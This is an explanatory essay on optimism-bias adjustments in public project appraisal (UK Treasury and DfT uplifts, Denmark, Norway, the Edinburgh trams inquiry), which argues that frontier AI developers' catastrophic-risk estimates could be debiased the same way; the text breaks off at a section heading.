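# Requiring bias adjustments to risk estimates in frontier AI safety frameworks

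## What is a debiased risk estimate?

A bias adjustment corrects an estimate by an amount based on how wrong similar past estimates were. If an agency's last fifty roads cost on average 30% more than it had forecast, a bias adjustment adds 30% to its forecast for the next road. The agency's own forecast is the base estimate, the corrected forecast is the debiased estimate, and the road's final cost is the outturn. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, dates the first requirement to make such adjustments to 2003, when the UK government introduced one for large public projects.

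Companies that build the most capable AI systems estimate how likely those systems are to contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and use the estimates to decide what to release. A debiased risk estimate is one that has been corrected for the errors in comparable estimates. Corrections of this kind have been compulsory longest in public projects, and the case for them began in psychology.

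### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that scientists and writers tend to underestimate how long a project will take, even after long experience of missing their own schedules. They called this the planning fallacy and attributed it to people relying on singular information, which concerns the case at hand, such as a particular tunnel and its suppliers, instead of distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. Writing in *Harvard Business Review*, Lovallo and Kahneman (2003) called forecasting from the details of the case the inside view, and forecasting from how long such projects usually take the outside view.

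The inside view errs towards optimism partly because problems that are each unlikely can together be likely. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. If there are ten such problems, each independent and with a 10% chance of happening, each looks unlikely enough to leave out of the plan, but there is about a 65% chance that at least one will happen and delay the opening.

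The planning fallacy affects small projects such as student theses. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their theses for a realistic submission date. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and fewer than a third met their own date. Even when asked to assume that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of only 48.6 days. These averages exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

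A course coordinator with these figures could correct next year's predictions without knowing anything about the individual theses. The average student took 64% longer than the average prediction, so the coordinator adds 64% to each new prediction, and a 30-day prediction becomes a debiased estimate of 49 days. That percentage is an uplift, and the earlier students are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to predict its likely error. The uplift corrects the average error but doesn't identify which students will be late. The Waterloo students' worst-case dates were much less biased than their realistic ones, but they missed the actual date by just as much, about 23 days early or late.

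The students' own predictions were still worth having. Those who named later dates did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. Kahneman and Tversky wanted to keep that knowledge, and proposed pulling the expert's figure only part of the way towards the average of the reference class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and results. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If the publisher's hunches had no predictive value, ρ would be zero and the best guess for every book of this type would be 4,000 copies.

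Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies very large projects, turned the idea into a procedure for public works called reference class forecasting. It usually uses the percentage overruns of past projects rather than their absolute costs. Kahneman and Tversky had recommended this because development projects in unrelated technologies may have unrelated costs but still be similar in how realistic their planners were. Choosing the class still takes judgement, and Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's remark that it "involves both art and science". A broad class supplies many cases, some of them irrelevant, while a narrow one may have too few to show how bad outcomes can get.

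### Optimism, misrepresentation and uncertainty

An average overrun of 40% shows that the estimates were too low but not why, because at least three causes can produce the same figure.

One is honest optimism. Optimism bias, in the psychologists' sense, is a systematic tendency to expect better results than experience warrants. The Waterloo students had no budget to win by naming an early date, and Kahneman and Tversky noted that the planning fallacy often appears even where underestimates carry a penalty. (Officials use the term more loosely. A 2002 study for the UK Treasury, which Park quotes, defined optimism bias as the measured gap between estimate and result, whatever had caused it.)

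Estimates can also be biased by strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately skewing an estimate to win approval. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg had replied to Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 article in the same magazine, arguing that they underrated this motive and that adjusting a forecast under pressure from superiors is deception, not a fallacy. Lovallo and Kahneman answered that Flyvbjerg was assuming that experts learn from past overruns, so that only deceit could explain why overruns continue, and that there were several reasons to doubt this.

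Kahneman later asked to meet people who worked under such pressure, and Flyvbjerg arranged an interview with planning officials in New York. The two eventually agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both operate, and that the mix depends on the stakes. Researchers find optimism in the laboratory, where nobody's budget is at risk. Misrepresentation is likely to dominate when the decision is whether to spend billions on a subway line, though optimism is also present.

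Uncertainty can also produce overruns, even when estimates are unbiased. Suppose five projects will each cost 100, and their estimates are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, which are right on average. A ministry with money for two picks the two that look cheapest, expects to pay 170, and pays 200. The 18% overrun comes entirely from selecting the projects with the lowest estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that this happens whenever noisy estimates influence which projects go ahead. They then simulated the size of the effect using 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the truth, added random error that was zero on average, and chose the 100 schemes with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen schemes overran by roughly 15% when the errors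 were about 30% (one standard deviation), and by around 30% when the errors were 50%. Average overruns in the 21 studies they cite range from zero to 50%, so selection alone could account for much of what people had taken as proof of lying.

Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is good evidence of deception from other sources, but argue that the overruns do not provide such evidence. Eleven years later, Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, still thought it unclear how much of the total overrun the psychological and political biases explain. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, review other critics, who attribute overruns to the complexity of big projects and ordinary forecasting error, and conclude that the question is far from settled.

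A correction based on past results compares estimates with outcomes, so it doesn't require knowing whether the estimators were deceiving themselves or the ministry. If past outcomes exceeded estimates by 40%, new estimates are raised by 40% in either case. The correction also accounts for the average effect of selection, provided the past cases were selected in a similar way.

People who bias their estimates on purpose can offset an uplift they expect. Suppose projects of some type cost 140 for every 100 estimated. An honest optimist still estimates 100, and the uplift turns it into 140. A promoter who knows the uplift is coming can estimate 80, which becomes 112, so the project again looks cheaper than it is. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about how well reference class forecasting would correct deliberate bias. Flyvbjerg argued in 2006 that it had little potential where political and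 economic pressure was the main cause of inaccuracy. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it would reduce deliberate bias too, since it bypasses the estimator's reasoning and goes straight to results, as long as independent agencies carry out the check. Their independence matters a great deal because an outsider is most likely to ask why the base estimate has fallen to 80. By 2021 Flyvbjerg was also presenting the method as a way to reduce both optimism and deliberate bias.

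### Adjustment and margin

A bias adjustment corrects the central estimate in line with past experience. Contingency is the money or time that a budget then holds in reserve in case the result is worse than the adjusted estimate. The two are easy to confuse, and planners often describe both with percentiles: a project has a 50% chance of costing no more than its P50 value and an 80% chance of costing no more than its P80.

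Suppose a project has a base estimate of 100, and half of similar past projects overran by more than 40% and one in five by more than 70%. The debiased central estimate, or P50, is 140, and the P80 is 170. A sponsor who wants 80% confidence therefore needs a contingency of 30 on top of the 140. A sponsor who instead adds 30 to the unadjusted base estimate gets a budget of 130, which will probably be too small even though the sponsor believes it is cautious. Kahneman and Tversky warned that planners who add a "slippage factor" rarely add enough, because the new estimate stays anchored to the original.

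Official practice in the UK treats what is left of a bias correction as a reserve. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the finance ministry's manual for judging spending proposals, defines contingency as the remaining optimism bias adjustment plus the value of any risks that have not been prevented. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* gives the example of an unusual civil engineering project with a base estimate of £100 million. The official table suggests an uplift of up to 66%, which brings the total to £166 million. The planners then find a risk worth £30 million and spend £10 million to remove it. The base estimate rises to £110 million, the adjustment falls to £36 million, and that £36 million becomes the contingency. It was originally a correction for expected error, but a reader of the final budget could easily mistake it for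 spare money.

If a developer estimates the chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000, and comparable estimates have proved too low by a factor of three, the debiased estimate is 3 in 1,000. Adding a safety margin is a separate decision. For example, the developer might refuse to proceed unless the debiased estimate is well below the highest risk it would accept.

How wide a margin should be depends on how well people judge their own uncertainty, and the evidence suggests they judge it poorly. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer typically fell outside those ranges more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. Their ranges were well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities matched observed frequencies. Kahneman and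 Tversky attributed this to forecasters facing the same task every day and soon learning the result.

### From project costs to AI risk

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. The developer names in advance the dangers it will look for, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and the level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. It tests new models against those levels and then judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. That judgement is the risk estimate, and developers often express it as a verbal band, such as "very low", rather than a number. If the estimate is within the framework's limits, the developer can release the model. Otherwise it is supposed to add safeguards or hold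 the model back.

An underestimate at that point can win approval for a release that a more accurate figure would have stopped, just as a low cost estimate can for a railway. All three causes of error could be at work. The staff who make the estimate may be sincerely optimistic. Their employer has a large stake in the release, which puts the decision towards the end of Flyvbjerg's scale where he expects misrepresentation. That is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence about any particular company. And if a developer releases only the models with low estimated risk, the selection effect means that even unbiased estimates will, on average, understate the risk of the released models.

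Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked against outcomes the way cost estimates for public projects can. Thousands of public projects have known final costs, which show how far off the estimates were, and Flyvbjerg's 2021 article alone draws on 2,062 of them. Nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe of the kind the frameworks address, but that is only weak evidence about the quality of the estimates. If a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and is right, the chance of five years without one is 99.5%. If the true figure is ten times higher, the chance is still 95%. Five years without a catastrophe therefore does little to distinguish a good risk estimate from one that is wrong by a factor of ten.

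Kahneman and Tversky recognised that some forecasts have no past cases to draw on, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia. For some of these, they suggested starting from similar cases. An expert predicting England's share of the world market for a transport technology that barely existed could start from England's share in other advanced technologies, then consider how this one might differ. A bias adjustment for AI risk would similarly need to draw on estimates that resemble the catastrophic ones but whose outcomes eventually become known.

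## How did governments calculate and require bias adjustments?

Until 2003 the UK Treasury allowed for over-optimistic estimates only indirectly, through the discount rate, which is the percentage by which officials mark down costs and benefits for each year they lie in the future. The 6% rate included an unstated allowance for risk. The Treasury hired the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald to work out a replacement. Its *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) objected that the old method gave every project the same allowance, however risky it was, and that a high rate favours projects that put off their costs, because it shrinks distant costs the most. The replacement was an explicit percentage for each type of project, based on how past projects had turned out.

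### Fifty past projects

Mott MacDonald began with 80 large projects from the previous twenty years, 60 of them from a Treasury list, and found usable records for 50. All had cost more than £40 million in 2001 prices. After removing inflation in building costs, the consultants compared each project's actual results with the estimates in its business case, the document that sponsors submit for approval. When the government bought projects in the traditional way, keeping most of the risks itself, capital costs exceeded the estimate by 47% on average and the works took 17% longer than planned.

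Privately financed projects, in which a company pays for construction and the government pays for the finished service, overran by only 1%, but the two figures measure different things. The consultants took the private-finance estimates from a later stage, when sponsors had settled more of the details, and counted only the government's extra capital payments, excluding overruns that the company absorbed.

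Mott MacDonald acknowledged that fifty projects were a small sample once split into six types. One project greatly affected the 214% average for equipment and software development, and another, which had a major environmental problem, strongly influenced the 44% average for ordinary civil engineering. The records were also poor. The consultants sometimes couldn't tell whether an original estimate already included contingency. Some business cases didn't indicate the expected benefits, and operating costs were available for very few projects.

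To find the causes, researchers interviewed people about each project and attributed 100% of its overrun to a list of risks, giving each risk a share. The biggest cause was usually an inadequate business case, meaning one that poorly defined the project's requirements or scope. Mott MacDonald concluded that overruns come from failing to identify and manage risks. The consultants had also seen evidence "on several occasions" that sponsors had set their cost estimates at the figure needed for approval, which is strategic misrepresentation. But the rule that followed is based on the first explanation and assumes that better risk management makes estimates more accurate.

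### The Treasury's table and formula

In 2003 HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* turned these results into a table of uplifts for officials to use when they had no better evidence of their own.

| Project type | Examples | Capital cost uplift | Works duration uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | Offices, prisons, general hospitals | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | Specialist hospitals | 4–51% | 2–39% |
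| Standard civil engineering | Most new roads | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | Innovative rail projects | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | Software, manufactured equipment | 10–200% | 10–54% |
| Outsourcing | Facilities management | 0–41% (operating costs) | None |

The Treasury's upper bound for capital costs is roughly the average overrun that Mott MacDonald had recorded for traditional projects of each type, so some past projects had overrun by more. The lower bound is the level that Mott MacDonald thought sponsors could reach by the time they signed a contract, if they managed risks well and kept up recent improvements in practice. The uplift for a £100 million road could be anywhere from £3 million to £44 million.

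Officials choose the project type, start at the upper bound, and reduce it for each cause of overrun that the sponsor has brought under control. Each cause has a share of the historical overrun, taken from the interviews. The official gives it a mitigation factor between 0, if the sponsor has done nothing about it, and 1, if the sponsor has dealt with it completely. The formula is:

uplift = upper bound × (1 − sum of each cause's share × its mitigation factor)

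The Treasury's example is a specialist hospital with a base estimate of £100 million and a starting uplift of 51%. The sponsor will consider only experienced contractors, is reusing a proven design, has researched future demand and knows the site well. This earns full credit for four causes, whose shares of the uplift are 5%, 3%, 6% and 1%. The business case accounts for another 23% but still lacks detail, so its factor is 0.4 and it contributes 9.2%. The credits add up to about 24%, which reduces the uplift to 51% × (1 − 0.24), or about 39%. The debiased estimate falls from £151 million to £139 million. The precautions cost £890,000, which brings the total to nearly £140 million.

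HM Treasury hoped that the hospital's uplift would fall to its lower bound of 4% by the time of the contract. For the formula to give 4%, the sponsor would have to show that it had dealt with 92% of the historical causes of overrun. But outside influences, such as economic shocks, changes in the law and new technology, account for 27% of the overrun on such buildings. A sponsor who eliminated every other cause, but none of these, would still need an uplift of about 14%.

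Under the formula, sponsors can also get credit for precautions that the starting figure already reflects. The 51% is an average over past projects, and some of their managers had presumably surveyed their sites and hired good contractors too. If every new sponsor took the same care as its predecessors and claimed a reduction for it, the corrected estimates would again be too low on average.

The Treasury required "clear and tangible evidence" of mitigation, and said that someone independent should verify it before the uplift was reduced. One way to do this was a Gateway Review, in which a team from outside the project examines it before its next stage. But the Treasury also advised officials to withhold approval or attach conditions if the uplift remained high. Sponsors therefore had a strong motive to argue for a lower one, and the mitigation factors were largely a matter of judgement.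 An LSE blog post about HS2, Britain's high-speed railway, later recommended raising the lower bound of each uplift range and narrowing the range to ten percentage points, to leave policymakers less discretion.

Mott MacDonald had too little data to propose uplifts for benefits, or for operating costs outside outsourcing. The Treasury asked officials to work out how large an error in these estimates would change the decision, and how likely such an error was. The figure at which a project stops being worthwhile is called a switching value. In a 2026 example from HM Treasury, an investment expected to cost £2 million has a switching value of £2.58 million, so it stays worthwhile with an overrun of up to 29%. Officials can calculate a switching value without any record of past errors, but it doesn't correct the estimate.

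### The current Treasury rule

UK government departments and their agencies must follow the Green Book when they develop proposals that involve significant public spending. In the 2026 edition, HM Treasury tells them to make explicit adjustments for optimism bias at the outset, raising costs and durations and lowering benefits. They should base the percentages on the average error in their own past forecasts or those of similar public bodies. Some have gathered their own evidence, including Homes England, the government's housing agency, which commissioned a study of past costs to inform its adjustments. Bodies without such evidence can still use the Treasury's generic table, and the 66% uplift in the Treasury's June 2026 example dates back to Mott MacDonald's 50 projects.

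Under the Treasury's 2003 formula, officials reduced the uplift by a cause's share of past overruns. They now reduce it in proportion to the risk they have prevented, measured in pounds. In the engineering example from the previous section, planners cut the £66 million adjustment by £30 million, the full cost of the risk they had prevented. That deduction is right only if the risk was certain to happen, and the Treasury does not give its probability. If the probability was 50%, preventing the risk lowered the expected cost by only £15 million, and the adjustment should fall to £51 million.

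### Choosing the chance of an overrun

A minister can't tell from a range such as 6–66% how likely a project is to stay within a given budget. The Department for Transport wanted uplifts that showed this likelihood, and commissioned them from Flyvbjerg and COWI, a Danish consultancy. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), they sorted past projects into three reference classes: roads, rail, and "fixed links" (bridges and tunnels). Within each class, they measured how far each project's final cost had exceeded its budget at the time of approval, in constant prices, and arranged the overruns as a probability distribution.

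The uplift then depends on how much risk the funder will accept. For a road estimated at £100 million, a funder who accepted a 20% chance of going over budget added 32% and budgeted £132 million, while one who accepted a 50% chance added 15% and budgeted £115 million. (For a £300 million metro, the guidance gives a budget of £504 million at a 20% chance of going over, but the 57% uplift for rail produces £471 million.) Flyvbjerg recommended accepting a 50% chance only for funders who can tolerate high risk or who have many projects, so that savings on some can pay for overruns on others.

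Flyvbjerg was stricter than the Treasury about mitigation. He thought sponsors could argue that their base estimate was already a fair central forecast only if they had done more to analyse and reduce risk than the average project in the class, so that they got no credit for ordinary care. He warned that deciding where a project belongs in the distribution is itself open to optimism bias, and that managers might treat the uplift as money available to spend. He suggested making local authorities pay part of any overrun and using independent appraisers with the power to enforce their findings.

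The Department updated the figures sixteen years later using many more projects, many of them from a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects published the results in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020). The table compares the uplifts for a full business case, the last stage before the final decision to build.

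| Class | Projects, 2004 | 50% level | 80% level | Projects, 2020 | 50% level | 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Fixed links | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

For a rail project with a base estimate of £200 million, a sponsor who accepts an even chance of overrunning would use the 2020 figures to add 19% and budget £238 million. A sponsor who wants 80% confidence of staying within budget would add 60% and budget £320 million. Under the 2004 figures, the first sponsor would have added 40% and budgeted £280 million. The median uplift for rail fell by about half when the consultants enlarged the class of past projects, while the 80% uplift hardly changed. The central correction can therefore depend heavily on which past projects they include.

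The median is also the wrong figure for a funder with many projects, because a few enormous overruns pull the average above it. In the 2020 rail class the average overrun was 30%. If a ministry approves ten £200 million railways and adds the median uplift to each, it sets aside £2.38 billion but should expect to spend £2.6 billion. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance treated the average and the 50% level as the same, which is true only if large overruns and large savings balance out. Oxford Global Projects recommended averages for deciding whether a project is worthwhile, but calculated them after dropping the most extreme 5% of results at each end. The dropped overruns are so large that the true average is higher than 30%.

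### How the uplift changes as a project advances

A British transport project goes through a strategic outline, an outline and then a full business case. The 2004 uplifts covered only the full business case, and the 2020 update added the earlier two. The results for the £200 million railway are as follows.

| Business case | Median | Average | 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline | £238m (19%) | £312m (56%) | £442m (121%) |
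| Outline | £238m (19%) | £266m (33%) | £354m (77%) |
| Full | £238m (19%) | £260m (30%) | £320m (60%) |

As planning advanced, the median overrun stayed the same and only the risk of very large overruns shrank. The consultants had expected the whole distribution to improve, and they suggested three reasons why it didn't. Much of the risk lies in construction, and planning doesn't remove it. Planners tend to stay close to their first estimate, so its bias persists. The largest overruns often come from major changes in a project's scope, which most projects never go through.

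The pattern may rest on less evidence than the sample sizes suggest. For rail, roads, fixed links, buildings and rolling stock, the 80% level falls by exactly 44 percentage points between the first and second business cases and by 17 between the second and third. Five independent sets of projects would be very unlikely to produce identical drops. The consultants probably estimated the effect of planning stage once and applied it to each class, in which case the five classes don't independently confirm the pattern.

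The consultants also tested whether foreign projects are a fair guide to British ones. For roads, with 202 British cases, three of four statistical tests showed a difference in cost overruns, and the consultants recommended using British data alone. For rail they found no significant difference, but only 18 of the 355 projects were British, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Their rule was to use international data wherever there were fewer than 20 British cases. A rail sponsor therefore gets a large reference class, but its relevance to Britain is uncertain and its most recent project dates from 2011.

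### What the Department for Transport requires

The May 2024 edition of the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* adopts the average uplifts. Sponsors add 56%, 33% or 30% to the base capital cost of a large new railway, depending on the stage, and 46%, 23% or 20% to that of a road. The department also publishes the full curves in a workbook, so sponsors can test other levels of risk.

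A sponsor can argue for a smaller uplift if it has strong evidence, such as a large set of similar schemes and independent checks on its estimate. The Department ultimately decides which uplift to use for funding. It does not generally expect an uplift below the next stage's uplift unless the sponsor can justify it. For a road at the first stage, that would mean a minimum of 23%, but the guidance gives 46% as its example, so it is unclear how far a sponsor can lower the uplift.

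Sponsors can also report a cost estimate based on a quantified risk assessment instead of the uplift. Projects with a base cost above £5 million in 2010 prices need this assessment, in which the sponsor lists the specific risks, estimates the cost and likelihood of each, and combines them. This is an inside view, and the Department for Transport acknowledges that the biases affecting the base estimate are likely to affect it too. The Department advises sponsors to calculate the estimate both ways and expects them to justify any gap. It expects most to report the figure with the uplift.

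The uplift is compulsory only in the economic case, the part of the business case that compares a project's costs with its benefits. The financial case, which covers budgets, can use percentiles from the sponsor's own risk assessment. An uplift based on past overruns can therefore lower a railway's estimated value for money without increasing its budget.

The Department also does not prescribe an uplift for benefits, even though the 2020 update found that passenger numbers on new railways averaged 25% below forecast. Instead, sponsors test lower demand in a sensitivity analysis. If a railway's forecast benefits are twice its costs, a 30% cost uplift reduces the benefit-cost ratio from 2.0 to about 1.5. If benefits also fell short by 25%, the ratio would be about 1.2.

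### Ireland, Denmark and Norway

Ireland's guidelines for national roads follow the British transport model, with uplifts drawn from a reference class of past road projects.

In the mid-2000s, Denmark adopted a simpler system for state road and rail projects that builds the correction into the budget. Planners add a fixed 50% to the base estimate at the preliminary stage and 30% when parliament decides whether to build. Of that 30%, the agency running the project gets 10 percentage points and the transport ministry keeps the other 20 in a central reserve. This addresses Flyvbjerg's worry about managers spending the uplift, because they have to ask the ministry for most of it. Fixing the percentage also prevents sponsors from using mitigation factors to argue for a lower uplift, but it means a simple road gets the same uplift as a difficult tunnel.

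Norway relies on an independent estimate instead of a standard uplift. Since 2000 its finance ministry has required outside consultants to review large state projects before the government asks parliament for the money. The threshold was originally 500 million kroner and is now 1 billion for most projects. The consultants work for the finance ministry, not the agency that wants the project, and produce their own probability distribution for the cost. Parliament usually sets the spending limit near the figure that the project has an 85% chance of not exceeding, while the agency gets a target close to the median (P50). A research programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology collects the estimates and final costs so that researchers outside the sponsoring agencies can check how accurate the reviews were.

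## Did project sponsors comply, and how did they weaken the adjustments?

A sponsor complies formally by including an uplift in its business case, but it complies in substance only if the uplift is about as large as past overruns justify and the people who approve the project use the corrected figure. Anyone can check for an uplift by reading the cost table, but they would need data on similar projects to judge whether it is large enough, and access to the people who made the decision to find out whether it affected them.

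### What auditors found

*Option Appraisal* (2011), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, assessed 53 cost-benefit analyses prepared by government departments. It rated 23 as good or better and found weaknesses in the other 30. The main weaknesses were poorly developed alternatives, costs and benefits with no money value attached, and unstructured qualitative arguments. The report found no significant link between a project's size and the quality of its appraisal. Departments evidently often applied the Green Book poorly, but the headline findings don't include how many of the 53 analyses adjusted for optimism bias or whether the adjustments were large enough.

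The National Audit Office also described conditions that would make such a rate hard to calculate. Outsiders did not examine most business cases. Departments had no systematic information on the quality of first drafts, and few routinely compared original estimates with later results. Regulations received more scrutiny because an independent committee reviewed the assessments behind them. The committee judged 44% of a batch of 189 assessments unfit for purpose.

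Inquiries into single projects give far more detail. They can show how a sponsor weakened an uplift, but not how many others did.

### The Edinburgh trams

The City of Edinburgh Council chose a company that had never delivered a similar project, Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), to build a tram line. The line was £400 million over budget, five years late and smaller than intended, according to Holyrood's *‘Litany of avoidable failures’ on Edinburgh trams, inquiry concludes* (2023). The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* put the cost of the whole line, including a later extension to its planned terminus, at more than £1,043 million, nearly double the original £545 million.

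Lord Hardie, who chaired the public inquiry, examined TIE's treatment of uplifts in *Risk and optimism bias*, a chapter of the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's final report. The inquiry also commissioned an expert report from Flyvbjerg and his colleague Alexander Budzier, *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), which put the overrun at 52% after inflation. That was about twice the median for the 63 light rail projects in their database, but 23% of those projects had larger overruns.

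TIE first weakened the uplift by choosing a favourable reference class. Light rail belonged in HM Treasury's class of non-standard civil engineering, which had a starting uplift of 66%. In 2005 TIE classified the trams as standard, which lowered the starting uplift to 44%. TIE said that Mott MacDonald had advised this, but the standard class in Mott MacDonald's study consisted of three English road schemes. The available funding exceeded the base estimate by 54%, enough to cover an uplift of 44% but not 66%. TIE's risk manager told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that the higher allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system" or alarm funders.

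TIE could instead have used the Department for Transport's 2004 uplifts for rail, which the consultancy Arup had taken into account when reviewing the tram's business case that year. The 57% uplift for 80% confidence would also have exceeded the available money.

TIE justified its choice of class by arguing that the non-standard projects did not reflect Britain's forty years of experience with light rail. Later, Transport Scotland, the national agency providing most of the money, called a 12% risk allowance optimistic for a rail project. TIE and the council replied that their way of buying the works gave the trams a different risk profile from a traditionally procured railway. Cantarelli and colleagues describe uniqueness bias as a tendency to disregard other projects, however similar, because "our project is different".

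Some projects really are different, but it is hard to decide what should count as evidence of that. In oral evidence to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2018), Flyvbjerg said that a team with a documented run of ten projects delivered on budget would deserve a smaller uplift, though he had never come across such a team. He said a new procurement method would justify a smaller uplift only if it had already produced better results elsewhere. When he asked planners how their project compared with the reference class, they had always said it was no better and no worse. But those planners were already using his method, so they were probably less inclined than most to claim an exception.

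TIE also cut the uplift from 44% to 24% by claiming that it had already reduced the risks. The person responsible for each risk judged how far they had dealt with it, and TIE averaged the answers. It attributed the lower uplift to progress on all 237 risks on its list, not to the removal of particular ones. Arup had warned in 2004 that averaging the mitigation factors would probably make the uplift too low.

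TIE expected the uplift to fall to nearly zero by the time it signed the contracts, largely because of its procurement strategy. But in the Mott MacDonald study, procurement accounted for only 2% of the overrun on non-standard civil engineering. The strategy also depended on completing the design before agreeing a price, and on moving underground pipes and cables before the tram works began. TIE did neither in time, so the reduction it expected relied on precautions it never carried out.

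### Replacing the uplift with a risk analysis

By late 2006 TIE had dropped the uplift and relied on a quantified risk analysis built from its own staff's estimates of each risk. It then budgeted at the 90% confidence level (P90) instead of the more usual 80%, and argued that this extra caution covered optimism bias.

The P90 was based on the same people's judgements as the rest of the analysis. If staff leave out some risks and underestimate others, every percentile will be too low. For example, the risk allowance for moving pipes and cables was just under £11.5 million, but that work overran by about £50 million.

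TIE also claimed that its P90 allowance was larger than the official guidance required. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this against the December 2007 risk analysis, which covered two phases of the line with a combined base estimate of £528.4 million. TIE's P90 allowance was £51.6 million. The Department for Transport's guidance called for the average result of the risk analysis, £38.6 million, plus 6% of the sum of that average and the base estimate, another £34 million. The required allowance was therefore £72.6 million, £21 million more than TIE's.

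Flyvbjerg had a stake in the subject of his testimony. He had co-written the 2004 guidance and told the inquiry that he was involved in a business that compiles reference class data. But this calculation uses only TIE's figures and the official formula.

Full compliance would not have helped much. An allowance of £72.6 million is about 14% of the base estimate, while the 2004 rail figures implied £211 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £301 million for an 80% chance. The 6% in the official formula was the same as Mott MacDonald's lower bound for non-standard civil engineering, which was a target for well-managed projects. The 2006 guidance made it the standard allowance for any light rail project at a late stage of planning.

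Other projects had the same problem. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) compared the uplifts then required at the full business case with the average overruns that Oxford Global Projects had measured.

| Class | Required uplift | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 3% | 22% |
| Rail | 4% | 30% |
| Fixed links | 6% | 28% |
| Buildings | 6% | 44% |

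The two columns start from different estimates, which De Reyck and colleagues thought might explain the gap. Sponsors added the uplift to an estimate that already included the average result of their risk analysis, while the consultants measured overruns from the base estimate alone. The Department for Transport has similarly cautioned that a measured optimism bias of 20% does not mean sponsors under-forecast costs by 20%, because the measurement leaves out contingency.

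Sponsors' risk analyses would have had to be quite pessimistic to close the gap. If a railway has a base estimate of £100 million and an expected cost of £130 million, a 4% uplift is enough only if the risk analysis has already added £25 million, or 25%. TIE's risk analysis had added about 7%. A sponsor that followed the rule exactly could therefore still approve a project on a figure that was much too low.

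### Cutting the allowance to fit the budget

TIE's total estimate for the main section, from the airport to Newhaven, hardly changed between 2005 and 2008, but the split between base estimate and allowance did. The table uses figures from Flyvbjerg and Budzier, who give the allowance for 2005 and 2006 only as a percentage. The split for those years assumes that TIE applied the percentage to the whole base estimate.

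| Date | Total | Allowance for risk and optimism | Base estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | £484m | £94m | £390m |
| 2006 | £500m | £54m | £446m |
| December 2007 | £498m | £49m | £449m |
| May 2008 | £512m | £31m | £481m |

An uplift is meant to absorb some growth in the base estimate, which tends to rise as planners learn more. But by the time TIE signed the contracts, the base estimate had risen by 23%, which used up almost all of the 24% uplift from 2005. Only about 6% was left to cover construction, and the design was still unfinished.

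The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry found that TIE made some of the later cuts to keep the total within budget. In February 2008, negotiations with the contractors and other changes added a net £18.65 million to the cost, and TIE kept the total the same by reducing the risk allowance by that amount. A sponsor can properly reduce the allowance if the contractor accepts a risk in return for a higher price, but these contractors had not accepted the risks. TIE also removed its entire allowance for procurement risk while it was still negotiating the contracts. Its new risk manager objected by email that TIE was cutting the allowance without having transferred or closed the risks.

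By March TIE had also lowered its confidence level from 90% to 80%, which reduced the allowance from £31 million to £28 million. Lord Hardie accepted that 80% would have been a normal choice at the start. But TIE made the change after the council had approved the project, and he did not believe that anyone had explained it to council officials.

In May, just after signing the contracts, TIE took another £1.3 million from the allowance. Changing one risk in the spreadsheet altered all the others, so the risk manager replaced the formulas with typed numbers. He told colleagues this would help get the result past the council, adding "I doubt they will notice what I have done". A senior colleague told the inquiry there had been no subterfuge, but Lord Hardie rejected that claim.

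These sums were small compared with the final overrun, and the allowance would have been far too low even without the changes. But Lord Hardie concluded that the attitude behind the changes contributed materially to the overrun. If councillors had known how much risk they were accepting, they might have paid more for a safer contract or built less of the line.

### Why outside reviews did not stop it

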